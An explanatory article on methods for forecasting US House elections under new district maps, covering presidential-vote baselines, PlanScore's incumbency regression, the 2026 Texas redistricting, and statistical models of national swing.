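The national vote on which a baseline is centered can change a national seat forecast considerably. Kenny and colleagues center their baseline on a national vote that is 51.5% Democratic, and their model treats swings toward either party as equally likely. They estimate that each additional point of the national vote is worth 7.8 House seats, so centering the same baseline on a tie would lower the expected number of Democratic seats by about a dozen. A tie is a sensible center for testing whether a map favors one party,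 but an analyst predicting a particular election should use the national vote expected that year.

The swing must also be measured from the same election as the baseline. Suppose polls put Democrats five points ahead nationally, or about 52.5% of the two-party vote. An analyst starting from 2024 should add about 3.3 points to the Democratic share, while one starting from 2020 should add only 0.2. Adding the larger swing to the 2020 baseline would overstate the Democratic share by about three points, which that baseline already includes.

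### How much weight the newest election gets

Averaging two elections means guessing how much of the change between them will last. Equal weights keep half of the change in the baseline, weighting the newer election three times as heavily keeps three-quarters, and using only the newer election keeps all of it.

The Cook Political Report, which rates congressional races, publishes a Partisan Voter Index that compares each district's vote in the last two presidential elections with the national vote. According to the American Redistricting Project, the index originally weighted the two elections equally, but before the 2022 midterms Cook gave 2020 three times the weight of 2016. *Charlie Cook Releases the New House PVIs* reports that the 2025 edition uses 2020 and 2024 and gives 2024 more weight.

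The weighting of past elections matters little in most places. The change in weights before 2022 moved the index by more than a point in only 7% of House districts, and some of the largest shifts came from Hispanic voters in Florida and Texas. In the new 28th District of Texas, the centered Democratic share would be about 49% with equal weights, 47% with three-to-one weights and 45% with 2024 alone.

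All of these methods assume that a trend will stop or partly reverse. If voters kept moving in the same direction, even the most recent election would be out of date. The Texas Tribune noted that the Hispanic-majority counties the new map relied on had been moving right since 2016, so a continued shift was a real possibility.

### How the choice changed the picture of the 2026 maps

In 2026, The New York Times and Politico reported that Republican redistricting had reduced the number of competitive House districts. Both counted a district as safe if either candidate had won it by more than ten points in the 2024 presidential election. Rodden repeated the count for Florida, Missouri, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee and Texas, using the average of all statewide races from 2016 to 2024 instead.

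On the 2024 presidential vote, only five of the new districts in these six states were between 45% and 55% Democratic, compared with 15 on the longer average. The two methods also gave opposite directions of change in Texas and Florida. On the 2024 vote, the number of competitive districts fell from two to zero in Texas and from five to one in Florida. On the average, it rose from two to four in both states and from three to four in North Carolina, and did not change in the other three.

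This is probably partly because mapmakers used the 2024 results to draw the lines. Rodden infers from the large number of districts just above 55% Republican that mapmakers were aiming for that level. A mapmaker who looks for precincts where Republicans did well in 2024 will find some where the party is consistently strong and others where it had an unusually good year. The 2024 vote therefore tends to make the new districts look safer for Republicans than they are, even if it is a good baseline for districts drawn before 2024.

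But some of the difference between five and 15 comes from the national mood. Rodden's average is not centered, and it includes years that were much better for Democrats than 2024. With so many districts just above 55%, a shift of two or three points makes several of them competitive. Rodden notes that the larger count was close to what betting markets implied, and that the Democrats' House campaign committee was targeting 13 seats in these states, up from three in 2024. These facts are weak support for using the longer average as a baseline, since bettors and strategists also expected a midterm swing against the president's party.

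Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company, looked at many of the same statewide races in December 2025 and concluded that the new maps would work as intended. It mainly compared each district's 2024 presidential vote with the nation's. In Texas, Ohio, Missouri and North Carolina, only five of 51 Republican-held seats leaned Republican by less than 10 points. In the midterms from 2006 to 2022, the party out of the White House won 37% of seats that leaned 5 to 10 points against it and about 10% of those that leaned 10 to 20 points.

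That record may overstate how reliable the baseline will be for the new maps. Most of the districts in it were drawn before the presidential election used to measure them, so their mapmakers could not have fitted the lines to that election's results.

Decision Desk HQ also counted how often Republicans would have carried the new Texas districts in 14 statewide races since 2016. They would have carried the 35th in all 14 races, but the 28th and 34th in fewer than half. Counting wins is a useful check on a single election, but it ignores margins. Trump, for example, would have carried the 35th by only two points in 2020. The 14 races also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they took place on only a few election days and many voters chose the same party for every office.

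The choice of election affected national tallies too. In April 2026, Axios' *Trump's redistricting war leaves Republicans worse off* applied past presidential votes to the old and new maps of seven states. Harris would have carried six more seats under the new maps than the old ones, but Biden only two more. Both figures included the Virginia map, which the state's supreme court struck down on May 8 (PBS, *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down Democrats' redistricting plan, dimming party's midterm hopes*, 2026). Without the four extra seats Democrats hoped for there, the Democratic gain would be about two seats using the 2024 vote and could become a loss using the 2020 vote.

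Comparisons of this kind also show fewer gains than mapmakers count. In Texas, only three of the five targeted seats change sides, whether the baseline is the 2020 or the 2024 presidential election. Biden carried the other two, the 28th and 34th, in 2020 and Trump carried them in 2024, under both the old and new lines. The Republican goal of five seats included these two because Democrats still held them in the House.

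### Whether the shift in South Texas would last

Hispanics make up about 87% of adult citizens in the new 28th District and 72% in the new 34th, according to Silver Bulletin's *How many seats will Texas redistricting cost Democrats?*. The right baseline for these districts depended mostly on whether these voters would stay with the Republicans after 2024. Before the election, PBS described the map's central uncertainty as whether 2024 was a lasting realignment or a high point for the party.

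The argument that the change would last was based on how long it had already gone on. Trump won less than 30% of the vote in the Rio Grande Valley in 2016 but carried all four of its counties in 2024. Silver Bulletin, an election-analysis newsletter, wrote in August 2025 that unfavorable polls were far from enough to show that the trend was over, partly because pollsters had struggled to measure the Hispanic vote.

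Texas Hispanics have been much less predictable than white voters. In exit polls from 2016 to 2024, the Republican share ranged from 34% to 55% among Hispanics but only from 66% to 69% among whites. A single past election is therefore a less reliable baseline for forecasting the Hispanic vote.

Cruz's result is stronger evidence, because he and Trump, both Republicans, faced the same electorate and national mood. Jones and King report that Trump won Texas Latinos by 55% to 44%, while Cruz won them by only 50% to 47%. Cruz received 400,000 fewer votes than Trump statewide, so the gap was not limited to Latino voters. Still, it suggests that part of the 2024 shift was specific to Trump, who would not be on the ballot in 2026.

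Later evidence also suggested a reversal. Axios' *The Texas GOP's Latino momentum is in peril* (2025) reported polls suggesting that Trump had lost nearly all of the 2024 gains. In New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, Democrats won back much of the Hispanic support they had lost. New Jersey is an imperfect guide to Texas, though, because Latinos in Texas are generally more conservative.

Democrats won 45% of Hispanic voters in Texas in 2024. If a partial reversal raised that to 51%, and Hispanics were 87% of those voting in the 28th, the Democratic share there would rise by about five points, just enough to erase Trump's ten-point lead. Silver Bulletin made a more careful estimate by combining exit polls with each district's turnout and population, then adjusting the results to match the 2024 vote. It found that if Democrats won Hispanics 51–49 and gained modestly among other voters,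 they would narrowly win the 28th and narrowly lose the 34th. If all groups moved equally, Democrats would need a ten-point shift in the national margin to hold both.

In March 2026, Jones and King criticized the mapmakers for treating Latino voters' 2024 shift toward Republicans as permanent. They expected Republicans to gain two seats, both outside South Texas. They thought Republicans would probably win none of the 28th, 34th and 35th districts if Latinos returned to their earlier 60–40 preference for Democrats, and that all three would be close if Latinos voted as they had for Cruz. *Texas Republicans' gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026) reports that Republicans won only one of their five target seats in November. A statewide swing toward Democrats also contributed to that result.

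A weighted average hides this kind of uncertainty. In the 28th, the centered Democratic baseline was about 45% if the 2024 shift lasted and 52% if it disappeared. An equal average gives 49%, which fits neither case. A forecaster could instead run some simulations from the 2024 baseline and the rest from the 2020 baseline, in proportion to how likely each case seems. Each simulation should use the same baseline year for all the South Texas districts, because Hispanic voters in neighboring districts would probably shift in the same direction. The model of Kenny and colleagues keeps the baseline fixed and draws each district's error separately, so it would underestimate the chance of one party winning all of these seats.

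## Predicting legislative votes from presidential votes and incumbency

House candidates can run ahead of or behind their party's presidential candidate, so even a well-chosen presidential baseline is not a forecast of the House vote. In 2024, 13 Democrats won districts that Trump carried and three Republicans won districts that Harris carried (Jacobson 2025, *The 2024 Presidential and Congressional Elections*). These 16 split results among 435 districts tied the record low from 2020. But if a map has several districts near 50%, a gap of one or two points between the presidential and House votes can decide seats.

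Kenny and colleagues use the baseline directly, which assumes that the gap is zero on average. The alternative is regression, in which the analyst collects past elections where the same district voted for president and for a legislator, finds the line that best predicts the legislative vote from the presidential vote, and applies that line to the proposed districts.

### PlanScore's regression

PlanScore fits its September 2025 model to elections from 2011 through 2024, separately for Congress and for state legislatures. For each, one version uses only the presidential vote and another adds incumbency. The congressional version without incumbency is:

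Democratic House share = 0.52 + 1.03 × (Democratic presidential share − 0.523)

Both shares are of the two-party vote. The average district in the data was 52.3% Democratic for president. The model subtracts that average from each district's presidential share, so the first number, the intercept, is the predicted Democratic House share in an average district, about 52%. The second number, the slope, means that each extra point of the Democratic presidential vote adds 1.03 points to the predicted Democratic House vote.

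The version with incumbency is:

Democratic House share = 0.51 + 0.87 × (Democratic presidential share − 0.523) + 0.04 × incumbency

Incumbency is 1 if a Democratic member is running again, −1 if a Republican is, and 0 if the seat is open.

Suppose a proposed district is 48% Democratic for president, or 4.3 points below the average. Without an incumbent, the predicted Democratic vote share is 0.52 − 0.044, or about 47.6%, so the district would be close. With a Republican incumbent, it is 0.51 − 0.037 − 0.04, or about 43.3%, which is fairly safe for Republicans. With a Democratic incumbent, it is about 51.3%, which is narrowly Democratic.

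Adding incumbency to the regression lowers the slope on the presidential vote from 1.03 to 0.87 because most Democratic districts have Democratic incumbents and most Republican districts have Republican ones. Without incumbency, the slope also includes part of the incumbents' advantage.

When a user marks every seat as open, PlanScore uses the version without incumbency. The slope in that version comes from elections in which incumbents were running in most districts, so it predicts roughly the average result with the usual mix of incumbents, not the result for an open seat. For a district that is 60% Democratic for president, it predicts 59.9%, while the version with incumbency predicts 57.7% for an open seat and 61.7% for a Democratic incumbent. If a user names an incumbent in even one district, PlanScore switches the whole plan to the version with incumbency and treats unmarked districts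 as open. The prediction for an unmarked 60% district then drops by about two points. A user who names some incumbents should therefore name all of them.

### Differences between states and years

These equations describe an average state in an average year. PlanScore also gives each state and each election year its own adjustments to the intercept, the slope and the value of incumbency. The full formula, in PlanScore's notation, is:

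y ~ N(Xβ + Xβ(state) + Xβ(year), σ²)

Here y is the Democratic share in one district election, and X contains the district's presidential vote, its incumbency, and a 1 for the intercept. The national coefficients are β, and the next two terms are the adjustments for the state and the year. N is a normal distribution whose variance, σ², sets the typical size of the district error.

Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. It estimates each state's adjustment together with how much states generally differ, and pulls an adjustment toward zero when there is little evidence for it. Idaho has only two House districts, so its line would stay near the national one unless its results were consistently unusual.

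The model is also Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, with a probability attached. The congressional slope without incumbency, for example, has a 95% probability of lying between 0.98 and 1.08. PlanScore randomly draws 1,000 complete sets of coefficients from these ranges, uses each set to predict the vote in every district, and then calculates average vote shares and each party's chance of winning from the predictions.

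The draws also include the adjustments for 2024 and a random adjustment as large as the differences between past election years. The 47.6% and 43.3% in the example do not include these adjustments, so the website would show different numbers.

| | Congress, without incumbency | Congress, with incumbency | State legislatures, without incumbency | State legislatures, with incumbency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
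| Average presidential share | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Intercept | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Slope | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Value of an incumbent | – | 0.04 | – | 0.05 |
| Typical difference in slope between states | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Typical difference in slope between years | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Prediction for a 48% district (Republican incumbent where included) | 47.6% | 43.3% | 47.6% | 42.8% |

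The predictions for a 48% district are nearly the same for Congress and for state legislatures, but the slope on the presidential vote varies more than twice as much from year to year in state legislative elections. Without incumbency, the slope's 95% range is also about twice as wide for state legislatures, from 0.85 to 1.04.

Year-to-year changes in the slope matter less for counting seats than they might seem to, because they move a prediction in proportion to the district's distance from the average. In a state legislative district 20 points more Democratic than average, a typical change moves the prediction by 2.6 points, but the district is safe anyway. In the 48% district, the same change moves the prediction by only 0.2 points. These changes are a bigger problem for measures of partisan bias that use the margin in every district, as PlanScore's scores do.

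### Using 2020 or 2024 presidential votes

PlanScore uses the model in the table for states where it lacks 2024 presidential results by precinct. The model relates the 2022 and 2024 House votes to the 2020 presidential vote and uses the yearly adjustments to account for the change in national mood since 2020. Where the 2024 precinct results are available, PlanScore uses a variant that so far covers only Congress and has almost identical coefficients. In the variant, the average presidential share is 0.515. The slope is 1.04 without incumbency and 0.87 with it, and the incumbent term is the same 0.04.

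The predictions can still be far apart because the two models start from different elections. In the new 28th District of Texas, the Democratic two-party share was about 54.5% in 2020 and 44.4% in 2024. The first model, without incumbency, predicts a House share of 54.3% from the 2020 vote, and the variant predicts 43.7% from the 2024 vote. The adjustment for 2024 should remove the roughly three points of the gap that came from the national swing, but not the local part, because the adjustments apply to a whole state or a whole year.

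The variant might overcorrect. Jacobson found that Trump's new appeal to Black and Hispanic voters had not extended to other Republican candidates by 2024. If so, Republican House candidates in heavily Hispanic districts should do worse than a line fitted to all districts predicts. A regression could allow for this by including the Hispanic share of each district's voters, but PlanScore uses only the presidential vote and incumbency.

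### What an incumbent is worth now

Voters are far less likely than they used to be to choose a president from one party and a House member from the other. Hicks and McKee report in *Redistricting does little to change which party people vote for* that 28% of voters split their tickets this way in 1980 and 11% in 2020. In two large surveys from 2024, 95% of voters chose the same party for both offices. The figures in the next table are from Jacobson.

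| House election | Correlation between House and presidential votes | Districts with split results | Value of incumbency, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.803 | 87 | 8.6 |
| 2008 | 0.851 | 83 | 7.1 |
| 2012 | 0.952 | 26 | 2.5 |
| 2016 | 0.950 | 35 | 2.9 |
| 2020 | 0.987 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 0.987 | 16 | 1.2 |

Split-ticket voters can decide a close race even if they are only 5% of voters, as long as most of them cross in the same direction. If all of them voted for Trump and a Democratic House member, the Democrat would run five points ahead of Harris. In most districts, split tickets in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a popular incumbent can win nearly all of the split-ticket voters.

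PlanScore's estimate of the incumbency advantage is four points, more than three times Jacobson's estimate for 2024. The gap is partly because PlanScore's figure is an average over elections since 2011, and the advantage was larger early in that period. But Jacobson's estimates for the seven regular House elections from 2012 to 2024 average only about two points, so the difference in periods can't explain the whole gap.

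The most likely explanation is that the two numbers measure different things. Jacobson adapts an index by Gelman and King that also accounts for which party won the seat last time, while PlanScore's regression does not. Voters in some districts prefer one party for Congress by more than their presidential vote suggests, whoever the candidates are. Those districts also tend to have incumbents from that party, so PlanScore's four points probably include some of this preference as well as the benefit of being the incumbent.

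The larger number may be appropriate for predicting the next election in an unchanged district, since the local preference will still be there. In a redrawn district, some of the voters who had that preference are gone. The choice can matter a lot. With a Democratic incumbent in the 28th District of Texas, PlanScore's variant predicts 48.9% for the Democrat before the adjustments for state and year. If the incumbent were worth only 1.2 points and everything else stayed the same, the prediction would be 46.1%, changing a near tie into a Republican lead of almost eight points.

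In PlanScore's model, the value of incumbency also varies by year, so the adjustment for 2024 can bring it closer to its recent level. The typical difference between years is two points, half the estimated value of incumbency.

### Incumbents with new voters

PlanScore treats an incumbent the same way whether the new lines keep all of the member's old constituents or hardly any. But some of an incumbent's advantage is a personal vote, the support a member earns by representing people, helping them with federal agencies and becoming a familiar name. Voters newly drawn into the district have no such history with the member.

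In 2012, Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, ran in a district that kept only 34% of his previous constituents. Born (2025), in *The Second Time's the Charm*, notes that Sessions's two-party share fell from 64.2% in 2010 to 59.6%, although the new lines had made the district 2.2 points more Republican. His share recovered to 63.6% in 2014. Opponents and the national mood can also change a member's results, so this example alone does not measure the personal vote.

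Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2000), in *Old voters, new voters, and the personal vote*, used redistricting to estimate the personal vote in House elections from 1872 to 1990. After redistricting, most incumbents run in a mixture of old and new territory, and voters in both parts see the same candidates and campaign. If the two parts have similar partisan leanings, the difference between the incumbent's vote in the old part and in the new part is an estimate of the personal vote. Ansolabehere and Snyder (2011), in *The Effects of Redistricting on Incumbents*, put the personal vote at four to five points, about half of a total incumbency advantage of eight to ten.

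If the same half-and-half division applied to PlanScore's four points, an incumbent who had represented 34% of the new district would get two points in full and 34% of the other two, or about 2.7 in total. This estimate is rough but probably better than giving every incumbent the full four.

However, the comparison between old and new voters has a weakness. Sekhon and Titiunik (2012), in *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments*, point out that the two groups had different representatives before the lines changed, so they could respond differently to the same incumbent even if mapmakers had picked the voters to move at random. Mapmakers also don't pick at random, and in both California and Texas, areas where the old incumbent had done poorly were more likely to move to another member's district.

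Texas offered a better comparison because it used new congressional maps in both 2002 and 2004. The 2002 map put some voters in a different district, and the 2004 map added some of their former neighbors to the same district. Both groups had the same candidates in 2004, and the main difference was that the first group had already been in the district for one election. Sekhon and Titiunik matched areas from the two groups that had similar past votes, turnout and registration.

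When voters had moved between the districts of two members of the same party, the incumbent did only 0.6 points better among those who had arrived earlier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the two members belonged to different parties, the difference was 11.9 points in 2004 and 3.9 points in 2006. The 2004 figure is imprecise, with a range from about 6 to 19 points, because only a few areas qualified. But a version of the older method showed a similar pattern in California in 2002, with estimates of 2.2 points for moves within a party and 10.3 points for moves between parties.

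It seems to matter where an incumbent's new voters come from. A Republican who takes in voters from a neighboring Republican's district might lose almost nothing, while a Democrat whose new voters previously had a Republican member could do noticeably worse among them than those voters' presidential vote suggests. Forecasters should be careful about applying estimates from the early 2000s to 2026, because incumbency was worth much more then.

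More recent studies find smaller effects. Born (2024), in *New Kids on the Block*, examined the last four rounds of post-census redistricting and found that the penalty for having new constituents weakened between 1992 and 2022, and was no longer statistically significant in 2022. Some of the decline occurred because members have become more willing to leave the district with most of their former constituents and run in one friendlier to their party, where they do well among people they have never represented. This makes the penalty look smaller than it would be for a member who had no choice of district.

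Pennsylvania, which got a new court-drawn map before the 2018 elections, is a closer parallel to the mid-decade changes of 2025 and 2026. Across the 11 districts where incumbents sought reelection, 31% of constituents had a new incumbent on the ballot. Hicks and McKee found that this had little or no effect on how those constituents voted. In precinct results, Democratic incumbents did about two points better in the redrawn areas, perhaps because voters there were more easily swayed in a strong Democratic year. A survey of individual voters showed no significant difference.

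In one Pennsylvania district, two incumbents ran against each other. Conor Lamb, a Democrat, defeated the Republican Keith Rothfus even though almost 80% of the constituents were new to Lamb and only 44% were new to Rothfus. PlanScore has no separate code for a race between two incumbents. Entering it as an open seat makes the most sense, since their advantages should roughly cancel.

Voters moved into an incumbent's district soon come to treat the member much as longtime constituents do. Born's 2025 study used a survey of 9,500 people interviewed around the 2012 and 2014 elections. In 2012, people who had a new incumbent because of redistricting were less likely to vote for that member than existing constituents were. Two years later, they approved of the member as much as longtime constituents did and had as much contact with the member's office. They were still less convinced that the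 member represented the district well, which cost the incumbent a few votes. A forecast for the first election under a new map should therefore discount incumbency more than a forecast for the second.

Leaving incumbency out is usually better for a forecast covering a whole decade, because members retire, lose or run for other offices, and nobody knows years in advance who will run in each district.

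### Seats that only one party contests

In some districts, especially in state legislatures, only one major party has a candidate. That candidate gets 100% of the two-party vote, which gives almost no information about how the district would vote if both parties ran. Including these results unchanged would distort the regression line.

One way to handle uncontested races is to delete them, but this wastes information, because a party often stays out of a race that it expects to lose. Another is to replace the result with a fixed value, such as 75% for the party that ran, which *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once* (Ebanks, Katz and King, 2023) describes as common practice. PlanScore instead estimates what the vote would have been if the race had been contested, using a method by Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Christopher Warshaw.

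In their model of House elections, Ebanks and colleagues define the effective vote as the share a party would have received if both parties had run. In a contested race, it equals the actual vote. In an uncontested race, it is unknown, so the model estimates it along with its other unknown quantities, using the district's other characteristics and the assumption that the unopposed candidate would still have won more than 50% of the vote.

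A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose only a Democrat runs, and predictions for contested races follow a bell curve with a typical error of five points. The last column gives the average of the part of the curve above 50%.

| Predicted Democratic share if both parties ran | Fixed value | Average effective vote |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 75% | 53% |
| 55% | 75% | 56% |
| 70% | 75% | 70% |

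The fixed value is reasonable for the third district but gives the Democrat about 20 points too much in the second. The effective vote stays close to the result expected from the district's past voting and reflects the uncertainty about whether the Democrat might have won the second district with, for example, 51% or 62%. A single estimate for each race, such as a fixed value, makes the data look more certain than they are unless the analyst includes the uncertainty in later calculations.

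The assumption that the unopposed candidate would have won is usually safe, because parties seldom give up seats they could win. It fails when a party misses a filing deadline or can't find a candidate in a district it might have won. This is probably more common in state legislative races than in races for Congress, and may be one reason PlanScore's slopes are less steady for state legislatures.

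### How PlanScore has tested the model

PlanScore publishes charts that compare the September 2025 model's predictions with the actual scores of past plans that had at least seven districts. The predictions are in-sample, meaning that PlanScore fitted the model to the same elections. A model nearly always predicts such elections better than new ones, because it was fitted to their peculiarities. The scores also measure the partisan bias of whole plans, so errors in individual districts can cancel out, and the charts don't show how often a party given a 70% chance of winning a district actually won it.

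A little out-of-sample evidence exists for an older PlanScore model, which covered only the elections from 2012 through 2018 and used one set of coefficients for both Congress and state legislatures. PlanScore reported in December 2020 that results were broadly similar when it set aside 10% of the data for testing, and that predictions for 2020 were "quite strong" in states where it had results. It gave no figures for either test.

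Setting aside 10% of the data is also an easy test if the other 90% includes districts from the same states and years. The model can then use those districts to estimate how much that year favored one party, which nobody knows before an election. A harder test is to leave out a whole election year and predict it from the others, as Ebanks and colleagues do with their model.

The stability of the coefficients is more encouraging. In May 2022, when the data ended with the 2020 elections, PlanScore estimated the congressional slope at 1.04 without incumbency and 0.85 with it. Adding two more elections and a new set of districts changed these estimates by only 0.01 and 0.02. Some similarity was inevitable because the two models share most of their data, but a sharp change in how House votes follow presidential votes would probably have moved the slopes more.

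## Modelling the shift that all districts share

Once analysts have an expected vote for each proposed district, they have to allow for a national shift toward one party. The simplest method is uniform swing, which adds the same number of percentage points to that party's vote share in every district and recounts the seats.

In June 2026, Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* calculated the swing Democrats needed for a House majority. Kamala Harris carried 205 districts under the old maps and would have carried 200 under the new ones, and a majority requires 218. An analyst can find this swing by ranking all 435 districts by Harris's margin and looking at the 218th, which she lost by 3.1 points under the old maps and 4.9 under the new ones. If every district moved equally, Democrats therefore had to improve on her margin by 4.9 points. Because she lost the national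 vote by 1.5 points, they had to win it by about 3.4, compared with 1.6 before redistricting.

These figures are margins, which change by two points for every point of the two-party vote that moves from one party to the other. The required swing in vote share was therefore about 2.5 points, or 0.10 on the logit scale.

The same method gives a less favorable result for Democrats in the redrawn states alone. They held 80 of the 181 seats there, and to keep that many they would have had to beat Harris's margin by 10.5 points. The 181 seats include Missouri's eight, but Missouri voted under its old districts, so the national threshold in November was probably slightly below 4.9 points, if it changed at all.

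Uniform swing is easy to check and needs no statistical model, but its forecast changes from no chance of a majority to certainty at a single threshold. In early June, Democrats led by almost six points in polls asking which party people would support for the House. Taken literally, the method makes a Democratic majority certain at that lead and impossible at a lead of three. In a real election, some districts would move by more than the national swing and others by less, and the national swing would also be uncertain.

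### From one swing to a range of outcomes

Gelman and King, in *Estimating the Electoral Consequences of Legislative Redistricting* (1990), turned uniform swing into a statistical model. They used elections to the lower houses of Ohio, Connecticut and Wisconsin from 1968 to 1980. When they plotted each Ohio district's 1974 vote against its 1972 vote, the points lay around a straight line with a slope of 1, as uniform swing predicts, but with a good deal of scatter. Their model keeps the line and adds the scatter:

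logit of the district's vote share = district effect + statewide swing + random error

Gelman and King measured the scatter by comparing pairs of elections. The change in a district's vote between two elections contains the random errors of both, plus any lasting change in the district, which should grow with the time between them. They calculated how much these changes varied for every pair of elections between 1972 and 1980, then estimated the variation for two elections zero years apart, where only the two random errors would remain. They estimated a typical error of 0.22 in Ohio and Wisconsin and 0.19 in Connecticut, or about five percentage points in a close district.

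With that number, an analyst can simulate a distribution of results from one election by treating each district's vote as one of many results it could have had that year. Suppose a group of similar districts averages 60% Democratic, a logit of 0.40, their usual leans typically differ from that average by 0.40, and one of them splits evenly. If the typical random error is 0.20, the best estimate of that district's usual lean is 0.08, or 52%, because part of its poor Democratic result was probably chance. This estimate is uncertain by about 0.18. To simulate another election, the analyst draws a lean from that range, then adds a statewide swing and a new random error. Gelman and King did this with a more flexible model of the districts that allowed for a Democratic group, a Republican group and a group with no clear pattern.

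The method estimates the size of the random error from several elections. Setting that size to zero reduces the model to uniform swing on the logit scale.

Four years later, Gelman and King extended the approach to a general method, the basis of their JudgeIt software, and applied it to the US House since 1900 and to competing plans for Ohio's legislature in 1992. The main addition is covariates, the known facts about a district that help predict its vote. Ebanks and colleagues describe the usual version as a regression, run separately for each election year, with covariates such as the previous vote, incumbency and whether both parties are running, plus a term for lasting peculiarities of a district. To evaluate a new plan, the analyst enters the covariates of the new districts. To estimate what would have happened without incumbents, the analyst sets incumbency to zero everywhere. Wolf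 (2017) explains in *Spatializing Partisan Gerrymandering Forensics* that, for a district that has already voted, the method combines this prediction with the actual result, so the estimate keeps part of the difference between the two. A proposed district has no result yet, so its forecast uses the prediction alone.

The regression has separate coefficients for each year, which absorb that year's national mood, but it doesn't describe how much the mood might differ in the next election. Ebanks and colleagues added a random national swing, along with several other changes, and tested both models on elections left out of the fitting. They looked at the Democratic vote in the median House seat, which decides the majority. The older model's 95% interval missed the actual vote in 20 of 27 elections, while the new model's interval missed none. The new intervals were about 1.4 times as wide for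 single districts but about five times as wide for totals such as the median seat. This difference would be expected if the older model mainly lacked a shared swing, which doesn't cancel across 435 districts as independent errors do.

### The model of Kenny and colleagues in full

The House model that Kenny and colleagues use for redistricting has three lines:

logit(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + βₜ + εᵢₜ

βₜ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

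εᵢₜ ~ Student's t, centered on 0, with scale s and ν degrees of freedom

Here yᵢₜ is the Democratic share of the two-party vote in district i in election t, αᵢ is the district's baseline, βₜ is the swing shared by all districts in that election, and εᵢₜ is the district error. The swing is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. The district error follows a t distribution, which resembles a normal one but makes very large errors more common. Gelman and King's 1990 model had already used the logit scale.

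To use the model, they need σ, s and ν, which they estimate from House elections since 1976 in which each party had exactly one candidate. They would have preferred to use presidential baselines for those elections too, but they lacked presidential results for the old districts. The model instead estimates each district's usual lean from its own House results, with a new estimate after each redistricting. Washington's 7th District, for example, has one lean for all its elections from 2012 to 2020.

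The forecast then discards these historical leans, because they describe districts that no longer exist. They were needed only to separate lasting differences between districts from swings and one-off errors. The forecast also discards the historical swings, because a particular year's swing, such as that of 1994, is not expected to recur. It keeps only how large swings and errors tend to be, and takes its baselines from precinct votes.

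| | Estimate | Standard error | In a close district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared swing (σ) | 0.117 | 0.021 | 2.9 points |
| District error (s) | 0.180 | 0.003 | 4.5 points |
| Degrees of freedom (ν) | 2.9 | 0.13 | – |

The shared swing should be under 2.9 points of vote share in either direction in about two elections out of three, and under 5.7 points in 19 out of 20. Kenny and colleagues estimate that each point shifts 7.8 House seats under the 2022 maps, so a typical swing of 2.9 points would shift about 23 seats.

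The standard errors show that the shared swing is much less well known than the district error. There were thousands of contested district races between 1976 and 2020, but only 23 national elections, each providing one swing. The true value of σ could plausibly be between about 0.075 and 0.16, or two to four points. Kenny and colleagues use the middle estimate in every simulation, which makes their ranges somewhat too narrow. They found no sign that swings have become larger or smaller since 1976, so it seems reasonable to use the older elections.

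The paper defines the baseline αᵢ as a vote share, but the equation needs the logit of that share. In Georgia's 12th District, the Democratic baseline is 43.9%. Entering 0.439 would put the district at 61% Democratic, and every other district would lean Democratic too, because a share can't be negative. With the correct value, −0.245, the published estimates reproduce the paper's 83% and 59% chances of a Republican win in the district, so the error seems to be only in the notation.

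### Why estimates of the swing differ

Other models give a different size for the shared swing, partly because they measure it from different starting points.

| Model | Elections | Swing measured around | Typical size in a close district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny and colleagues | House, 1976–2020 | Each district's usual House vote | 2.9 points |
| PlanScore, Congress | 2011–2024 | Prediction from the presidential vote | 3 points |
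| PlanScore, state legislatures | 2011–2024 | Prediction from the presidential vote | 2 points |
| Ebanks and colleagues | House, 1954–2020 | Prediction from the last House vote, incumbency and other facts | 5 points |

The close match between the first two rows is partly a coincidence. PlanScore estimates how far House results in a given year depart from what the presidential vote predicts. When both votes come from the same year, the presidential vote already reflects most of the national mood, so House results depart less from the prediction. PlanScore's congressional estimate also rests on only seven regular House elections, and its 95% interval runs from one to five points without incumbency. The interval for state legislatures is one to four points.

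The estimate from Ebanks and colleagues, 0.2 on the logit scale, is larger partly because their model starts from the previous House election. If that election was unusually good for Democrats, the prediction starts too high, and the swing term includes a correction for some of that excess as well as the new swing. If 70% of the last swing carries over into the prediction, and swings in different years are independent with a typical size of 0.117, the swing term would have a typical size of 0.117 × √(1 + 0.7²), or about 0.14. This would explain about a third of the gap. The rest may come from the older elections, from the other covariates' effects, which also vary from year to year, and from the small number of elections behind both estimates.

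Ebanks and colleagues also report that national swing is more than five times as important as district uniqueness, which they estimate at 0.036. In their model, district uniqueness covers only the lasting peculiarities of a district that the covariates miss. One-off surprises, such as an incumbent's sudden resignation, belong to a separate error term that the ratio leaves out, so the ratio is not a reason to ignore district errors.

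The choice matters for seats that look fairly safe. A party with a baseline of 54% has a logit of 0.16. Leaving district error aside, the probability of a shared swing large enough to flip the seat is about 9% if the typical swing is 0.117 and 21% if it is 0.2. For a map with a presidential baseline, 0.117 is the better match, because nothing in the baseline comes from the last House election. But Kenny and colleagues measured that swing around the long-run average of House elections, while they centered their forecasts on two presidential elections. If those two elections were unusual, the whole forecast is off by an amount that 0.117 does not cover.

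Omitting the shared swing is a bigger mistake than misjudging its size. An earlier PlanScore model, fitted to elections from 2012 to 2018, estimated the typical difference between years at four points, with an interval from one to 14. Yet its predictions assumed an average year and set the difference to zero, which the current models no longer do.

### Using polls to narrow the swing

A forecast for a whole decade needs the full range of swings, but polls can narrow that range for the next election. FiftyPlusOne, a polling and forecasting site, starts with the average lead in national House polls and adds the ground that the president's opponents usually gain before a midterm. The expected gain between July 30, 2026, and the election was 1.7 points, so a five-point Democratic lead on that date would become an expected win by 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about four.

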